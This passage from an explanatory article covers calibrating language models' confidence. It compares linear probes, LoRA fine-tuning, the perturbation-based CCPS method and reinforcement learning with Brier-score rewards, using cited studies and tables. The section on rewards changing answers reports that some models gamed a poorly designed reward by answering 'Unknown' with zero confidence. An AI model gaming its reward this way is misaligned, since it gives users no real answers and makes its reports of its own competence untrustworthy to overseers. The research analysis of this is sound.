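Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant and $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ with $r = 8$ have 65,536 together.

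Rescaling can lower the ECE, but it can't improve the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. The AUROC (the AUC from earlier) is here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe or a fine-tuned model can improve both the ECE and the AUROC, because it can use information that the original probability lacks and so lower the refinement error.

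### Same graded answers, different parameters

The best-known comparison of probes with fine-tuning is by Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They sampled about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, had each language model answer them, and graded multiple-choice answers by exact match and open-ended answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average over five subjects, compared with 16.8 points for a simple text search.

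They trained three kinds of judge on these grades:

| Variant | What training changes |
|---|---|
| Probe | A small neural network that reads the frozen model's last-layer features |
| LoRA | The same small network, plus LoRA matrices inside the language model |
| LoRA + Prompt | LoRA matrices only, with the model answering a written question about whether the answer is correct |

All three learned from the same graded answers, and each had a temperature fitted on 2,000 held-out examples. Any difference between the first two rows therefore comes from which parameters changed, not from the data. Most of the image experiments in earlier sections changed both the parameters and the data at once. This setting also favors a probe more than retraining the last layers of an image classifier on its own training images does, because the language model had never trained on these grades and its features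 hadn't already adapted to them.

Kapoor and colleagues tested six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form without the options. They show the scores in charts without printing the numbers. The probe beat methods without training on multiple-choice questions, but did clearly worse than LoRA + Prompt on open-ended ones. About 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

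To get this result with fine-tuning, Kapoor and colleagues had to add a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from those of the original model. The penalty lowered the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.716, so it improved calibration far more than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Kapoor and colleagues may not have used the best kind of probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds on five models, with 600 training examples per subject area. Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error for judging correctness, and small neural networks like the one Kapoor and colleagues used were substantially worse in every area. But Kapoor and colleagues had about 30 times as many examples, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

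Two of their other experiments suggest why the probe did badly. In the first, they replaced the language model's features with general-purpose sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, and these did about as well as the probe. In the second, they retrained LoRA + Prompt with the original grades but swapped every answer for a wrong one. The judge could then learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong, and it still matched the probe. The original LoRA + Prompt did much better than either. The probe may have learned mostly how hard each question was, while the fine-tuned model also learned something about whether the answer fitted the question.

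### New subjects, formats and tasks

Kapoor and colleagues' training data contained almost no social science, but LoRA + Prompt did about as well on social science as on other subjects. After training only on multiple-choice questions, it also judged open-ended answers better than a probe trained on open-ended answers.

The hardest test used 62 easy programming problems, because the training data contained no code. The baseline was a version of the probability for "True", and both methods used temperatures fitted on the original mix of datasets.

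| Model | Correct solutions | ECE, rescaled "True" | ECE, LoRA + Prompt | AUROC, rescaled "True" | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Fine-tuning improved the AUROC for all three models but made the ECE slightly worse for two of them. The judge could still rank the solutions, but its confidence no longer matched their accuracy. LLaMA-2 solved only two problems, yet the judge's average confidence in its solutions was close to 50%. With so few correct solutions, the AUROC for this model is a very rough estimate.

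Probes often lose their ability to rank answers when the task changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of several tasks and found that most pairs of probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the feature space. A probe worked on another task only when its direction was similar to that of the other task's probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical questions in a textbook style. The average AUROC fell by 0.095 on three other writing styles, and Platt scaling the probe's output couldn't recover this loss.

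Unlike those two studies, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared its probes with fine-tuning. Its classifiers were trained to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers, using about 25,000 answers mostly labelled by Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The table gives the AUROC for a linear probe alone and for the same kind of probe with LoRA.

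| Test data | Llama 8B, linear | Llama 8B, LoRA | Llama 70B, linear | Llama 70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, as in training | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Short trivia answers, as in training | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Long medical answers, not in training | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Mathematics, not in training | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

LoRA had the higher AUROC in every comparison, but by at most 0.05, and the linear probe lost almost no AUROC on medical answers. Large and varied training data may explain why these probes transferred so much better than those trained on one task. For the larger model on mathematics, the linear probe caught 69% of the incorrect answers and LoRA caught 65% when each wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues measured only how well the scores rank answers, so we can't tell from their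 results which method is better calibrated.

They also tried something close to LoRA + Prompt, fine-tuning the model to answer yes or no when asked whether a sentence contained an invention. This worked only marginally better than asking without fine-tuning, and on long answers asking did much worse than a probe. So a written question doesn't always help, although Kapoor and colleagues found that it did on exam questions.

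### What fine-tuning learns about correctness

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what the fine-tuned confidence depends on. They trained ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA and a linear probe together, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions from topics not in the training data, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

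They compared this confidence with a second quantity, output consistency, which is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option:

$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. Consistency and accuracy can differ sharply. If a model gives probability 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy on that question is 0.01.

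For Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence on arithmetic questions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were close to the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialties. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence depended more on consistency the further a question was from the training data. As a result, the trained models remained overconfident about unfamiliar questions on which they always chose the same wrong option.

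This limits the case for fine-tuning. On unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, the trained confidence largely reproduces information already in the model's answer probabilities, so rescaling those probabilities might do nearly as well. Yax and colleagues tested neither this rescaling nor a probe on fully frozen features. Their result also differs from the good transfer that Kapoor and colleagues found, perhaps because each of the models in Yax and colleagues' study was trained on a single dataset and predicted its accuracy before producing an answer.

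Fine-tuning can also improve calibration without improving separation. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence in words. On five datasets, its average ECE was 0.108, against 0.343 for the probability the model assigns to "True", but the average AUROC hardly changed (0.674 against 0.669). On trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.231 to 0.039 while the AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.682. The baseline's high ECE suggests that nobody had rescaled it. Fitting two rescaling parameters on held-out grades might have removed much of the same error without lowering the AUROC.

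### A frozen model with better features

The strongest evidence against the need for fine-tuning comes from Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. Their method, CCPS, never changes the language model. It works as follows:

1. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, take the last internal feature vector before the model chose that token.
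2. Find the direction in which a small change to the vector would lower the token's probability fastest.
3. Push the vector in that direction in five steps, and record how the model's output probabilities change.
4. Train a small classifier on these records to predict whether the answer is correct.

CCPS assumes that an answer is more likely to be right if it takes a large perturbation to change it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used Kapoor and colleagues' procedure to build their graded training data, and tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on three versions of MMLU. They compared CCPS with earlier methods, including Kapoor and colleagues' LoRA tuning. Relative to the strongest of these, CCPS lowered the ECE by about 55% and the Brier score by 21% on average, and raised the AUROC by six percentage points.

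Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained every method for the same number of steps, with the main settings taken from Kapoor and colleagues, but they also searched for the best architecture for CCPS, which probably gave it some advantage. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that good confidence estimates require changing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues showed only that a simple probe on one feature vector was not enough.

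### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding its outputs. Developers of reasoning models usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which tends to make the models overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

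$$c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence is $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which increases with $p$, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

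They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and tested it there and on six other datasets. For comparison, they took a model trained with the ordinary reward and estimated its confidence in several ways. The "second model" is a separate copy of the language model, fine-tuned only to judge answers.

| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
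|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL, probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary RL, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary RL, second model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RL with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The probe nearly matched the second model on ECE for familiar questions but was far behind on AUROC. The ordinary model was right 63% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.63 would have produced a Brier score of 0.233. The probe did no better than that, with a Brier score of 0.24.

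The table does not include recalibrated token probabilities. The raw token probabilities had the best AUROC on HotpotQA. Platt scaling would have kept that AUROC and probably removed much of the ECE, so it might have rivalled RL on familiar data. On the new datasets, its AUROC would still have been 0.60, well below the Brier-trained model's 0.68.

RL with the Brier penalty lowered accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%), and accuracy on the new datasets was slightly higher. The advantage was less clear after training on mathematics, where the second model and RL with the penalty both had an ECE of 0.10 on familiar problems, but the second model had the higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Part of the gain comes from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. When Damani and colleagues left this analysis out, the ECE on HotpotQA rose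 from 0.03 to 0.09.

Calibration and separation also improved unevenly in later work. *CALIBER* (2026) uses RL to calibrate models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, and compares its method with the strongest competing method on each of four benchmarks. With this method, the smaller model had the best ECE on all four benchmarks but the best or equal best AUROC on only two.

According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), reinforcement learning is the right tool when training reveals only the outcome of the action the model took. When the correct label is known, minimising a proper scoring rule directly leads to the same optimum without sampling noise. The label is known when a model learns to judge answers that have already been graded, so the supervised training used by Kapoor and colleagues is enough.

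### When fine-tuning changes the answers

Rescaling and probing leave the language model's answers alone. Fine-tuning can change them, and then the grades describe a model that no longer exists.

A badly designed reward can even encourage wrong answers. With the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$. This is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right, but 0 for a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive, unless the penalty is too heavy. With twice the penalty, the best expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 0.5.

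Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with some source documents missing. The table gives its accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
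| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, hard questions lost the largest share of their correct answers, as the formula predicts. Some models exploited the reward by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids this direct incentive by rewarding only the confidence in an answer the model has already generated, although the updated weights could still change its later answers.

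Training a judge can change the model's answers even when no reward depends on them. Obeso and colleagues measured this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama by comparing LoRA alone with LoRA plus a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the adapted and original models. They also had GPT-4.1 compare the quality of each version's replies with the original's.

| Version | MMLU accuracy | Share of replies preferred to the original's | AUROC for invented entities |
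|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model frozen | 70.9% | 50.0% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 63.4% | 35.9% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, with penalty | 71.2% | 52.8% | 0.890 |

The penalty prevented the loss of accuracy and kept about nine tenths of LoRA's gain in AUROC. The penalty's strength is one more setting to choose, and weaker penalties worked less well. At a fiftieth of the strength used here, MMLU accuracy was still only 67.6%.

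Some changes to the answers may be welcome. Obeso and colleagues give examples in which a lightly penalised model became more cautious. In one, it named the wrong referee for a match but added that it couldn't confirm the name. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the original model answered that it didn't know when asked a question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew the answer. After training, it declined both times. These are single examples, so they don't show how often fine-tuning helps.

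Fine-tuning for other purposes doesn't consistently improve or worsen confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The scores became significantly worse at identifying poor answers in 43 cases and significantly better in 47. This is another reason to refit a correction whenever the weights change.

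The surest way to keep fine-tuning from changing a model's answers is to keep two sets of weights. Kapoor and colleagues had the original model write every answer and used the LoRA version only to judge it, so the answers and their accuracy couldn't change. Yax and colleagues had to use two sets, because their adapted models could no longer answer questions. LoRA makes this fairly easy, since its small matrices can be switched on for judging and off for answering. But the system must process each answer a second time with the matrices on, whereas a probe can use the features that the model computes while it writes.
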